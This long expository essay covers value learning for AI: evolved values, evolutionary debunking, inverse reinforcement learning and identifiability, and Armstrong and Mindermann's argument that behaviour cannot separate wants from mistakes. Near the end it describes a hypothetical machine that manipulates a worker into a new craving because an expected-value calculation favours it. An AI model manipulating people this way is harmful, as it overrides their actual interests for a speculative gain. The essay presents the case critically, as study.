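In *Against Normal Function* (2000), the philosopher of biology Ron Amundson argues that biology does not support the belief that members of a species share one normal way of functioning. One of his examples is a goat born without working forelegs, which learned to get about on its hind legs. After it died, an anatomist found that its bones and muscles had adjusted to an upright posture as it grew. None of its ancestors had lived like that, but the goat was able to function in a way unusual for its species.

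Amundson distinguishes how well people do something from the way they do it. Someone in a wheelchair may cross a town as fast as a pedestrian, by a less common method. If she can't get into the library, that is because somebody built it with steps. In his view, many disadvantages that people attribute to abnormal bodies come from social judgements about which ways of doing things are acceptable.

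A defender of selected functions can reply that her legs still don't do what selection favoured legs for, and this seems right. Amundson's example is more damaging to the idea that she therefore has a reason to prefer walking. Boorse had already conceded that a nuclear-powered hovercraft might serve a person better than legs. If she only wanted to reach the library, a machine that helped her to travel in the usual human way would be treating the method as the goal.

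### Evolved values as a target for AI

The LessWrong post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* starts from the problem that machines meant to learn human values need a definition of them. The long-standing proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The post expresses doubt that anyone can tell whether this process would arrive at a single result. It suggests a biological definition instead, in which human values are the evolved adaptations that humans, as social animals, have about which outcomes they prefer.

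Some of these adaptations are simple tastes, such as liking flowers and temperatures around 75°F. Others are compromises that let people live together. A person may want the money in every bank vault, but people have also evolved to accept that most of it isn't theirs.

The author acknowledges that this approach "ducks" Hume's problem. Evolutionary psychologists ask what moral intuitions people have and why, which are factual questions. In most of the post, "should" is shorthand for what humans tend to judge that one should do, so the definition doesn't break Hume's principle. But the author also recommends it as the target for machines, and knowing what human values are is not enough to justify that recommendation. The added premise comes from engineering, where people make tools to benefit people. Many readers will accept that premise, but it is about what machines ought to do, and evolutionary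 psychology does not establish it.

The definition also leaves much undecided, as the author points out. Evolved intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose they rank human extinction below each of five possible societies that balance individual freedom and social cohesion differently, but don't rank the five against each other. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to order the societies, and all of them are compatible with human values as the post defines them, but a utility function that ranks extinction above any of the societies is not. In Dewey's terms, evolutionary psychology can eliminate some candidate utility functions, but a machine still has to choose among the rest.

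The proposal's main advantage over counting choices is that it can explain why people commonly want things that harm them. People love sugar and fat because those tastes suited hunter-gatherers in Africa, but in a modern city they lead to diabetes and heart attacks. The author expects machines to consider whether to serve the tastes people have or the ones people would have if they had evolved for their present surroundings. The machines might also look for a technical fix, such as a better version of the weight-loss drug Ozempic.

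The author admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. Human societies do, by leaving people alone when little is at stake and nagging them when a lot is. Most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. Where there is no easy fix, the author returns to something like Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the machines would discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more and "were more evolved". We know from biology that the taste for sugar is a misfit, but what to do about it depends on which of their wants people would endorse on reflection.

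*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* treats another misfit differently: people easily sympathise with machines that talk to them. The post calls it a category error to give such machines moral weight, because human moral intuitions evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, and it warns that the error could lead to human extinction. One reader replied that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless, and that they would not want to switch that intuition off, whatever evolution had to do with it. The danger may be a good reason to withhold power from machines, but it is not evidence that people don't value what this reader values, and the post's purpose was to define the values people have.

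In the discussion, the author explained that the definition covers what the great majority share because they share the genes for it. The author had not specified what to do if 96–98% of people have those genes and 2–4%, or 160 to 320 million of eight billion people, have different ones. In evolutionary terms, there would not necessarily be anything wrong with the minority, since selection can maintain two forms of a trait, as it did with the shirking wolves. A machine could follow the majority, but then frequency would again be the standard. It could instead keep only the rankings that both groups share, but if the minority didn't mind cruelty, the machine would no longer rank cruelty below kindness.

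### Does an evolved origin discredit a value?

If evolution gave people their values, that may be a reason to trust those values less. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain why with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

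In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. Selection shaped people's eyesight too, but accurate eyesight helped their ancestors survive, since those who misjudged the edge of a cliff left fewer descendants. Sharon Street argues that there is no comparable reason to think that knowing what is really good helped anyone have children. If she is right, evolved values would be very unlikely to match what is really good.

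The LessWrong post claims only that humans have these values, so its author could reply that doubts about whether the values are correct are no evidence against that claim. But Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter even when the target is simply what people prefer, because people may prefer to take such arguments into account. Suppose a man learns that his distrust of foreigners comes from ancient rivalry between tribes, and wants to be rid of it. A machine that acted on the distrust would ignore this preference about his own values.

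The most ambitious version of the argument is that all our values are hopelessly mistaken. Dale and Saad point out that nobody could then choose an aim for a machine, because any reason for choosing it would rest on a discredited value. Arguments against particular values are more plausible, but they are hard to limit to those values. A machine that learned to give up values with tribal origins might also stop valuing friends and family.

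Dale and Saad call all these arguments extremely controversial. They would rather have a machine revise its values too little than too much, which seems wise. Love of one's children and hatred of strangers may both have helped people's ancestors to reproduce, so anyone who wants to keep the love and drop the hatred needs a reason other than their evolutionary origin.

### What each standard would tell a pension saver

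The worker in the earlier example leaves a low default contribution unchanged, as most of her colleagues do. Suppose she does so because she cares much more about this month than about her old age, and that selection favoured this impatience among people who seldom lived to be old. By all three standards, she and most of her colleagues may be saving too little, which a count of their choices could not show.

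According to the theory of selected functions, nothing in her has malfunctioned. The theory has the advantage of explaining her impatience without treating it as correct because it is common. But concluding that the impatience is bad for her also requires a standard of harm, like the one Wakefield adds for disorders.

Foot could say that human beings need support in old age, so a person who makes no provision for it has a fault, however many people share it. But people have provided for old age through savings, children, neighbours and taxes, and none of these is obviously better suited to the human form of life than the others. Foot also needs the premise that the worker has reason to live as human beings need to, even where she would rather not.

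A machine that used the evolutionary definition would detect that her impatience suits a world in which few people reach 80, and would treat it as a possible mistake. It would also find that she wants to be comfortable in old age. Both wants come from evolved adaptations, so the machine needs a further premise about which should prevail. The LessWrong author proposes that the machine ask her.

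## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from behaviour?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes what people do and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, that would explain their behaviour. The method starts with these observations, although knowledge of evolution or human nature would give the machine some idea of what people need before it observes anybody. Whether the machine learns more than what people typically do depends on what it assumes about how they choose.

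### From rewards to behaviour and back

Researchers usually describe a person's circumstances as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- States are the ways things can be, such as being 35 with £10,000 in a pension plan.
- Actions are what the person can do, such as keeping the default contribution or raising it.
- Transition probabilities say how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
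- The reward function gives each action in each state a score.
- The discount factor says how much less a reward counts if it comes later.

With a discount factor of 0.98 a year, a reward thirty years away counts about 55% as much as the same reward today (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most total discounted reward. This works well for chess, where a win can score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It is much harder to write down a reward function for scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that instead use a record of what people did to infer the rewards they may have been pursuing. These people are called demonstrators.

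A machine could instead imitate people. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, compares the two approaches using a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's turns may fail at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that has inferred what the expert was looking for in a route can still choose a turn there. Similarly, a machine that copies workers' choices between two pension plans has nothing to copy if the employer replaces both. A machine that had inferred how much workers care about fees and retirement income could score the new plans.

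Economists also infer preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour alone cannot show what Danes would do under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, then used those preferences to predict the effects of other tax rates. Gillingham and colleagues found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, as judged by the inferred preferences.

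### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally, meaning that in every state her action is worth at least as much as any other, counting its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow. They could then describe all the reward functions that fit her behaviour, but there are too many. One of them gives every action a reward of zero, which makes all actions equally good and therefore fits any behaviour, whether she saves her money or spends it.

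Ng and Russell's solution was to prefer reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. According to Rawat and Rust, later work showed that this implicitly assumes that most things carry no reward. That assumption about what people want may be reasonable, but it does not come from observing their behaviour.

This approach makes little use of how common a choice is. Suppose that 80% of workers choose plan A and 20% choose plan B, and that a machine treats them as one perfectly rational demonstrator. Such a demonstrator would choose both plans only if they were equally good, so the machine must conclude that they are. If everybody chose A, the machine could conclude that A was at least as good as B, but not how much better, if at all. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out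 that a demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals nothing about how much worse the other actions are.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be the minutes a trip takes and the number of lane changes. A machine can do as well as the driver without being given the weights. If her trips average 30 minutes and 4 lane changes, a machine with the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Both average −38 if the weights are −1 per minute and −2 per lane change, and −50 if they are −1 and −5. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's own reward, even though it may not recover the weights.

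Frequency matters a great deal here. If 80% of workers are in plan A and the choice of plan is the only feature, the machine will match their average by putting 80% of workers in plan A. Its expected performance is about as good as theirs, which falls short of Shah's ambitious value learning. The guarantee also covers only the features the designer has listed. If the driver slows down near schools and the designer has not listed that, the machine can match the driver's averages on both listed features and still speed past schools.

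Many policies can have the same feature averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random one, on the principle that a model shouldn't assume any pattern that the data don't require. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path through the states the probability:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) ÷ the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths

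R(path) is the total reward along the path, and exp(R) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power R. One more unit of reward therefore makes a path about 2.72 times as likely. To find the weights, the machine starts with a guess and compares the averages it predicts with the drivers' actual averages. If it predicts six lane changes per trip and drivers average four, it increases the penalty for lane changes and compares again.

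Rawat and Rust report that this method correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes in a test on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Google Maps has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. These results are good evidence that the methods can learn which routes suit drivers, but weaker evidence about why drivers take them, because another reward function might predict the same routes.

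### A pension choice under noisy rationality

For a single choice between two options, the maximum-entropy formula is also the usual way to express noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often but make random errors. (Researchers also call it Boltzmann rationality.) The formula usually includes a rationality parameter, β:

P(A) = exp(βR_A) ÷ [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

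If β is zero, people choose at random. If it is very large, they almost always choose the better option. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking the natural logarithm gives:

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = β × (R_A − R_B)

When 80% of workers choose plan A, the left side is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, plan A's reward exceeds plan B's by 1.39. If β is 2, the difference is about 0.69, because more careful workers would produce the same split with a smaller difference in reward.

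A reward of zero for both plans no longer fits, since it would predict an even split. But the calculation gives only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.39 for plan A and 0 for plan B fit the data, and so do −98.61 and −100. A machine can therefore conclude that workers prefer plan A to plan B, but not that either plan is good.

Getting β wrong only rescales the reward function, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so plan A still comes out ahead. A more serious problem is that people may choose more carefully in some matters than in others. Suppose that workers pick the better of two pairs of shoes 95% of the time. With β at 1 for both choices, the machine infers a reward difference of ln 19, or about 2.94, between the shoes. It would conclude that the choice of shoes matters to workers more than twice as much as the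 choice of pension. A lower β for pensions might correct this, but these percentages cannot show how much lower it should be.

They also cannot show whether the 20% who chose plan B made a mistake. If they did, a machine that maximised the inferred reward would improve on typical behaviour by putting everybody in plan A. But Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming instead that everyone chooses what they judge best, and that the choices look random only because researchers cannot see all the reasons for them. Some of the 20% may have another pension elsewhere, and moving them to plan A could make them worse off. Treating them as mistaken would be much like what Quetelet did when he treated the spread around his average man as error.

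The workers may not even have made a choice. Suppose that plan A is the default, that 60% of workers never open the form, and that the other 40% have no preference and split evenly. Plan A ends up with 60% + 20% = 80% of the workers, and the machine infers an advantage of 1.39 for a plan that nobody prefers.

It can also get the ranking backwards. If 70% of workers never open the form and so stay in plan A, 10% choose A and 20% choose B, plan A again has 80%. But among the workers who chose, twice as many picked B as A, which puts B ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69. The machine treats inertia as a preference for A, as it might have done at the American company that raised its default.

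Steinhardt and Evans demonstrate a related error in a simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors becomes very confident, after six days, that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the learner attributes her behaviour to a lot of random error, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly its starting point. A learner that allows for people giving extra weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care. It does better because its designers already suspected that people procrastinate. It is harder to say whether a machine could work that out from behaviour alone.

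### What unlimited data leave open

Even if demonstrators really are noisily rational, and the machine has the correct β and unlimited observations of them, it cannot identify their reward function from their behaviour in only one environment, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action.

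One of Rawat and Rust's examples is especially relevant to the step from the typical to the good. With β at 1, let the reward for each action be the logarithm of how often people take it in that state:

R(action) = ln(P(action))

This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly. For the pension plans, it gives rewards of ln 0.8 (about −0.22) and ln 0.2 (about −1.61), which differ by 1.39 as before, so it does no extra harm in a single choice. It goes wrong when people do something because of what it leads to later.

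Suppose a student stays in to study on 90% of evenings because she wants to pass an exam. The logarithmic reward is about −0.11 for studying and −2.30 for going out, as if she enjoyed studying for its own sake. This reward predicts her evenings as well as the true explanation does. But if the college cancels the exam, the true explanation implies she will go out more, while the logarithmic reward implies she will still study on 90% of evenings. A machine with this reward function just imitates her, because the reward gives every future state the same value and so makes the same prediction however the consequences of studying change.

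Many other reward functions fit the same behaviour. We can make one from any that fits by adding a bonus for entering each state and a penalty for leaving it that is equal after discounting. The bonuses and penalties cancel out over time, so people would behave exactly as before.

Cao and colleagues show that the machine can recover the reward function up to a constant if it observes people with the same rewards acting under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. For example, watching the student in a term with no exam would help to show why she studies. But this result depends on people responding to each environment as the model predicts. Changing the default pension plan would not help in the same way, because the plans themselves would stay the same and a rational worker would have little reason to respond.

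Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues assume that readers who give up on a story get a reward of zero from then on. That seems plausible for a story, but it would be much less plausible to assume that leaving a pension plan is worth zero to every worker at every age. If such an assumption is wrong, the model may still fit people's behaviour perfectly while getting their rewards wrong.

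Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that this ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned, but they find no such guarantee for new environments. This is a serious problem for ambitious value learning, because a machine can hardly improve people's lives without changing their circumstances.

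### When the model of people is slightly wrong

Real people are not exactly noisily rational, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the result. Suppose that workers are evenly split on whether to give up 1 unit of reward now for some larger reward in thirty years. Under noisy rationality, an even split means that the two are worth the same to them today. If the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.98, the later reward must be:

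1 ÷ 0.98³⁰ ≈ 1.83

If it assumes 0.95, the later reward must be:

1 ÷ 0.95³⁰ ≈ 4.66

Changing the assumed discount factor by three percentage points makes retirement seem about two and a half times as important to the same workers.

Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of behaviour are robust to some kinds of error, but that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their other paper from the same year, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reaches a similar conclusion.

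Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Under those assumptions, better psychology would lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real cases lack. The logarithmic reward always fits, which suggests that this objection is right unless somebody restricts the candidate rewards in advance.

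Some errors are fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and so behave as if they had a reward function close to the true one. A machine that learns from them performs about as well in new environments as they do. Inertia may be a more serious error, because a worker who never opens the form can behave just like someone with the opposite preference.

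People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work that allowed for uncertain or imperfect demonstrators assumed that each person's policy stays the same. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a new employee who has just learned what a contribution rate is, and her early choices may be poor evidence of what she wants.

### Learning values by name

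The reward functions described so far are single scores, which don't show whether a driver takes a slow road to save fuel or to avoid discomfort. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn what each of several named values means in practice, and then how much weight each person gives it.

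In one of their examples, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are:

City: (2 × −1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

Motorway: (2 × −2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

A driver may prefer the motorway even though it is slower and she cares most about efficiency. Anyone who inferred her most important value from this one choice would get it wrong.

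The researchers supply the names of the values and assume that everyone agrees on what they mean. They also assume that people act rationally on a weighted sum of their values, with no negative weights. To teach the machine what a value means, they give it pairs of action sequences, each with a number for how much better one sequence fits the value than the other. The machine then uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's weights from its behaviour.

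They tested this on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The machine recovered the agents' weights almost exactly. For example, it learned 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose real weights were 0.2 and 0.8. It also correctly predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

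In the other simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The machine found the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, and predicted at least 95% of their preferences. But it sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two-thirds to efficiency. The machine inferred roughly 15%, 40% and 45%. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. If the city built a road that saved fuel but took longer, the machine might send this driver down it, even though she gives no weight to sustainability.

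These are good results under favourable conditions. The agents were computer programs that satisfied the researchers' assumptions, the number for each pair came from the true rewards and not from human judgement, and the machine learned the weights from the agents' exact policies instead of a sample of trips. Even with real people, the method would find the weights they give their values, not the weights they should give them. (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate set of weights for each agent, while *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with groups whose members disagree.)

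Developers of language models use a close relative of these methods. They ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict the replies. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, has the same form as noisy rationality:

P(people prefer X to Y) = exp(R_X) ÷ [exp(R_X) + exp(R_Y)]

If 80% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, X's score should exceed Y's by 1.39, the same as plan A's advantage over plan B. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Asking people for a judgement avoids one problem with the pension data, because leaving a form unopened can't count as preferring an answer. But the scores still come from what people typically prefer, so the developers need a bridge premise too.

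## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from their mistakes?

In the methods described so far, a researcher supplies the model of how wants turn into behaviour, usually some form of rationality. But people procrastinate, forget things and give in to temptation, so a machine has to tell their wants from their mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a machine can't learn to do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

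### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour by two things. One is a reward function R, whose scores run from −1 to 1. The other is a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, π:

p(R) = π

They assume that the machine already has the person's complete policy, π, and so can predict what she would do in any situation. Watching her for longer would give it no new information. It only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

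Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. If we assume nothing about how a worker's planning relates to what she wants, a worker who keeps whatever pension contribution rate her employer sets might want a comfortable old age or a miserable one.

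This is worse than the ambiguity in the last section, where the machine had a correct model of how people choose and could narrow down their rewards using their behaviour in different environments. Here π already covers every environment, so observing people in more of them would add no information.

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result, taken from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is about how badly the machine could do. The machine's regret is the most reward it could have earned minus the reward it did earn. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

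Suppose a machine must put a worker in plan A or plan B. The largest possible regret is 2, when the chosen plan scores −1 and the other scores 1. A machine that picks a plan without randomising risks the full 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is at most 1, and no other method gives a better guarantee. With ten plans, choosing at random still risks an average regret of 1.8. Since behaviour rules out none of these reward functions, watching the worker first doesn't improve the guarantee.

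### Five explanations of one worker

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour but that hardly anybody would accept. The table applies them to a worker who keeps a low default contribution, alongside a more sensible explanation and its reverse.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans | What a machine would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrastination | A comfortable old age | Keeps putting off the form | Raise her contributions |
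| Indifferent planner | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Acts as she does whatever she wants | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy planner | To do exactly what she does, which scores 1, while anything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | Leave her alone |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid what she does, which scores −1, while anything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Move her to any other rate |
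| Reversed procrastination | A miserable old age | Plans as a procrastinator with the opposite wants would | Cut her contributions |

We reverse an explanation by changing the sign of both its parts, the planner p and the reward function R. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Given −R, it produces p(−(−R)), which is p(R), so the behaviour is unchanged.

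All five explanations make the same predictions in every situation. Asking the worker doesn't help, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says she would like to save more, the greedy explanation is that she wants to say so. To treat her answer as true, the machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

A reversed explanation can be plausible. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had a very strong hand. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she probably will because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she probably will because he seems confident. In that situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

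Evidence about how Alice thinks might show what she wants. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she seems to want Bob. But this evidence goes beyond behaviour, and somebody must first establish that a given process in her brain represents the chance of winning.

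### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists can always invent strange theories that fit their data, but they usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that even a machine that prefers simple explanations could choose a degenerate one.

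Suppose that the shortest explanation of the worker's behaviour is a program of 1,000,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy. A few extra instructions turn that policy into the greedy explanation, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. If those instructions need 200 bits, the greedy explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to all three degenerate explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

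The other half of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable explanation is longer. One of their reasons is that a reasonable explanation has to specify the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate explanation contains no such detail. In the greedy one, for example, the worker never makes a mistake.

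They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct in systematically different ways, and people may change their minds about which answer to a puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. An explanation that settles such questions seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, despite thousands of years of trying.

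Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that even the first half is only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0". They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest score, take little space, though how little is a matter of intuition. They also call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and say that anyone who could define this precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

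Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner still does well if the measure also counts how long a program takes to run. The other two also do well if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but other degenerate explanations could meet that requirement by dividing their complexity between the two.

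### Could the right explanation also be the shortest?

The conjecture is the weak point of the argument. The shortest program that produces the worker's behaviour may do so using her actual wants and planning. The 1,000,000-bit program would then be the reasonable explanation, and the greedy explanation would be slightly longer because it would contain the reasonable one.

None of the reasons for the conjecture excludes this. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, and every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour. The shortest program that produces the behaviour also contains extra information, so an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour without being longer than that program. The long search doesn't exclude it either, since physicists haven't found a complete theory and few of them conclude that simplicity is a bad guide. For any history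 of the universe, there is a degenerate theory in which the universe starts empty and a single law lists everything that happens afterwards.

Even a small difference in length could be enough to favour one explanation over another. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and 200 would make it negligible. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the reasonable explanation to be longer than the degenerate ones. They haven't proved this, and it doesn't follow from the fact that degenerate explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one.

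But the objection doesn't show that the reasonable explanation is the shortest, and it is weak against the reversed explanation, which may differ in length from the reasonable one by only a few bits. Switching to another programming language could change the lengths by more than that, so the designer's choice of language could determine whether the machine infers one set of wants or the opposite. No observation would correct a mistake, because, as the follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, data never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless if we only want predictions, but a machine that acts on what the worker wants has to choose between raising her contributions and cutting them.

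The shortest program also need not contain anything that corresponds to wants. It might simulate the worker's brain, with many parts that affect what she does. Someone would then have to decide which parts are her aims and which interfere with them.

Simplicity does sometimes seem a good guide to motives. If a man says he cares about the poor but gives only when people are watching, it is simpler to suppose that he wants to look generous than that he cares and has several biases that hide it. But we could use the same reasoning to conclude that the employees in the American survey who said they were saving too little only wanted to sound prudent. How employees responded when one company made them choose suggests otherwise, but only if we assume that people are more likely to act on their wants when they can't put off deciding.

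### What Armstrong and Mindermann would add

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's is–ought problem, with a person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought". The comparison is looser than they suggest, because what a person wants is a fact about her, and a machine could know it without knowing what is good. But calling something she does a mistake implies a standard she has failed to meet, and her behaviour doesn't supply that standard.

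Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so we can't have reached this agreement through observation and simplicity alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

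It would not be safe for the machine just to spread its bets among the explanations. Another of their appendices concerns a machine that can manipulate people. Suppose it can leave a worker alone, which is worth 10 to her, or make her crave something that is very easy to supply. By her original wants, the result of manipulating her is worth 9. The machine thinks there is a 1% chance that the new craving would count as a genuine want, in which case satisfying it is worth 200. The expected value of manipulating her is:

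(0.01 × 200) + (0.99 × 9) = 10.91

The machine therefore manipulates her, although it is 99% sure that this makes her worse off. To prevent this, a designer would have to exclude the unlikely explanation or limit what the machine may do to people.

### Writing known biases into the planner

Designers can use what psychologists know about how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes planners that allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. One version divides a reward by 1 plus the number of days' delay. $100 now is then worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $100 in 30 days counts as about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as about $3.44, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum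 and then changes her mind when the $100 becomes available.

They simulated someone who goes out to eat three times. Twice she ends up at a doughnut shop, and once she goes to a vegetarian café by a long route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café as a random error. The researchers' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because someone who liked doughnuts best would have no reason to avoid the shop.

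Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% also thought she preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would think so. But if people took the most frequent choice as the preferred one, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

The inference about her preferences depends on the researchers' decision to treat discounting as part of the planner. They use "prefers" for the option that gives more reward once the discounting is removed. Another model could put the pull of a nearby doughnut into the reward function, so that she likes doughnuts best when they are close. Both models could predict the same outings, but a machine using the first would help her avoid the shop, while one using the second would take her there. The researchers supported their choice by comparing their model's inferences with people's, and they call for an alternative to human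 judgement as the standard.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and attributing a mistake to the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that he could write it again.

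They tried to have the machine learn the planner instead. Their demonstrators were computer programs that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave too much weight to nearby rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version with random noise in its choices. The machine represented the planner with a neural network and learned from 8,000 demonstrations.

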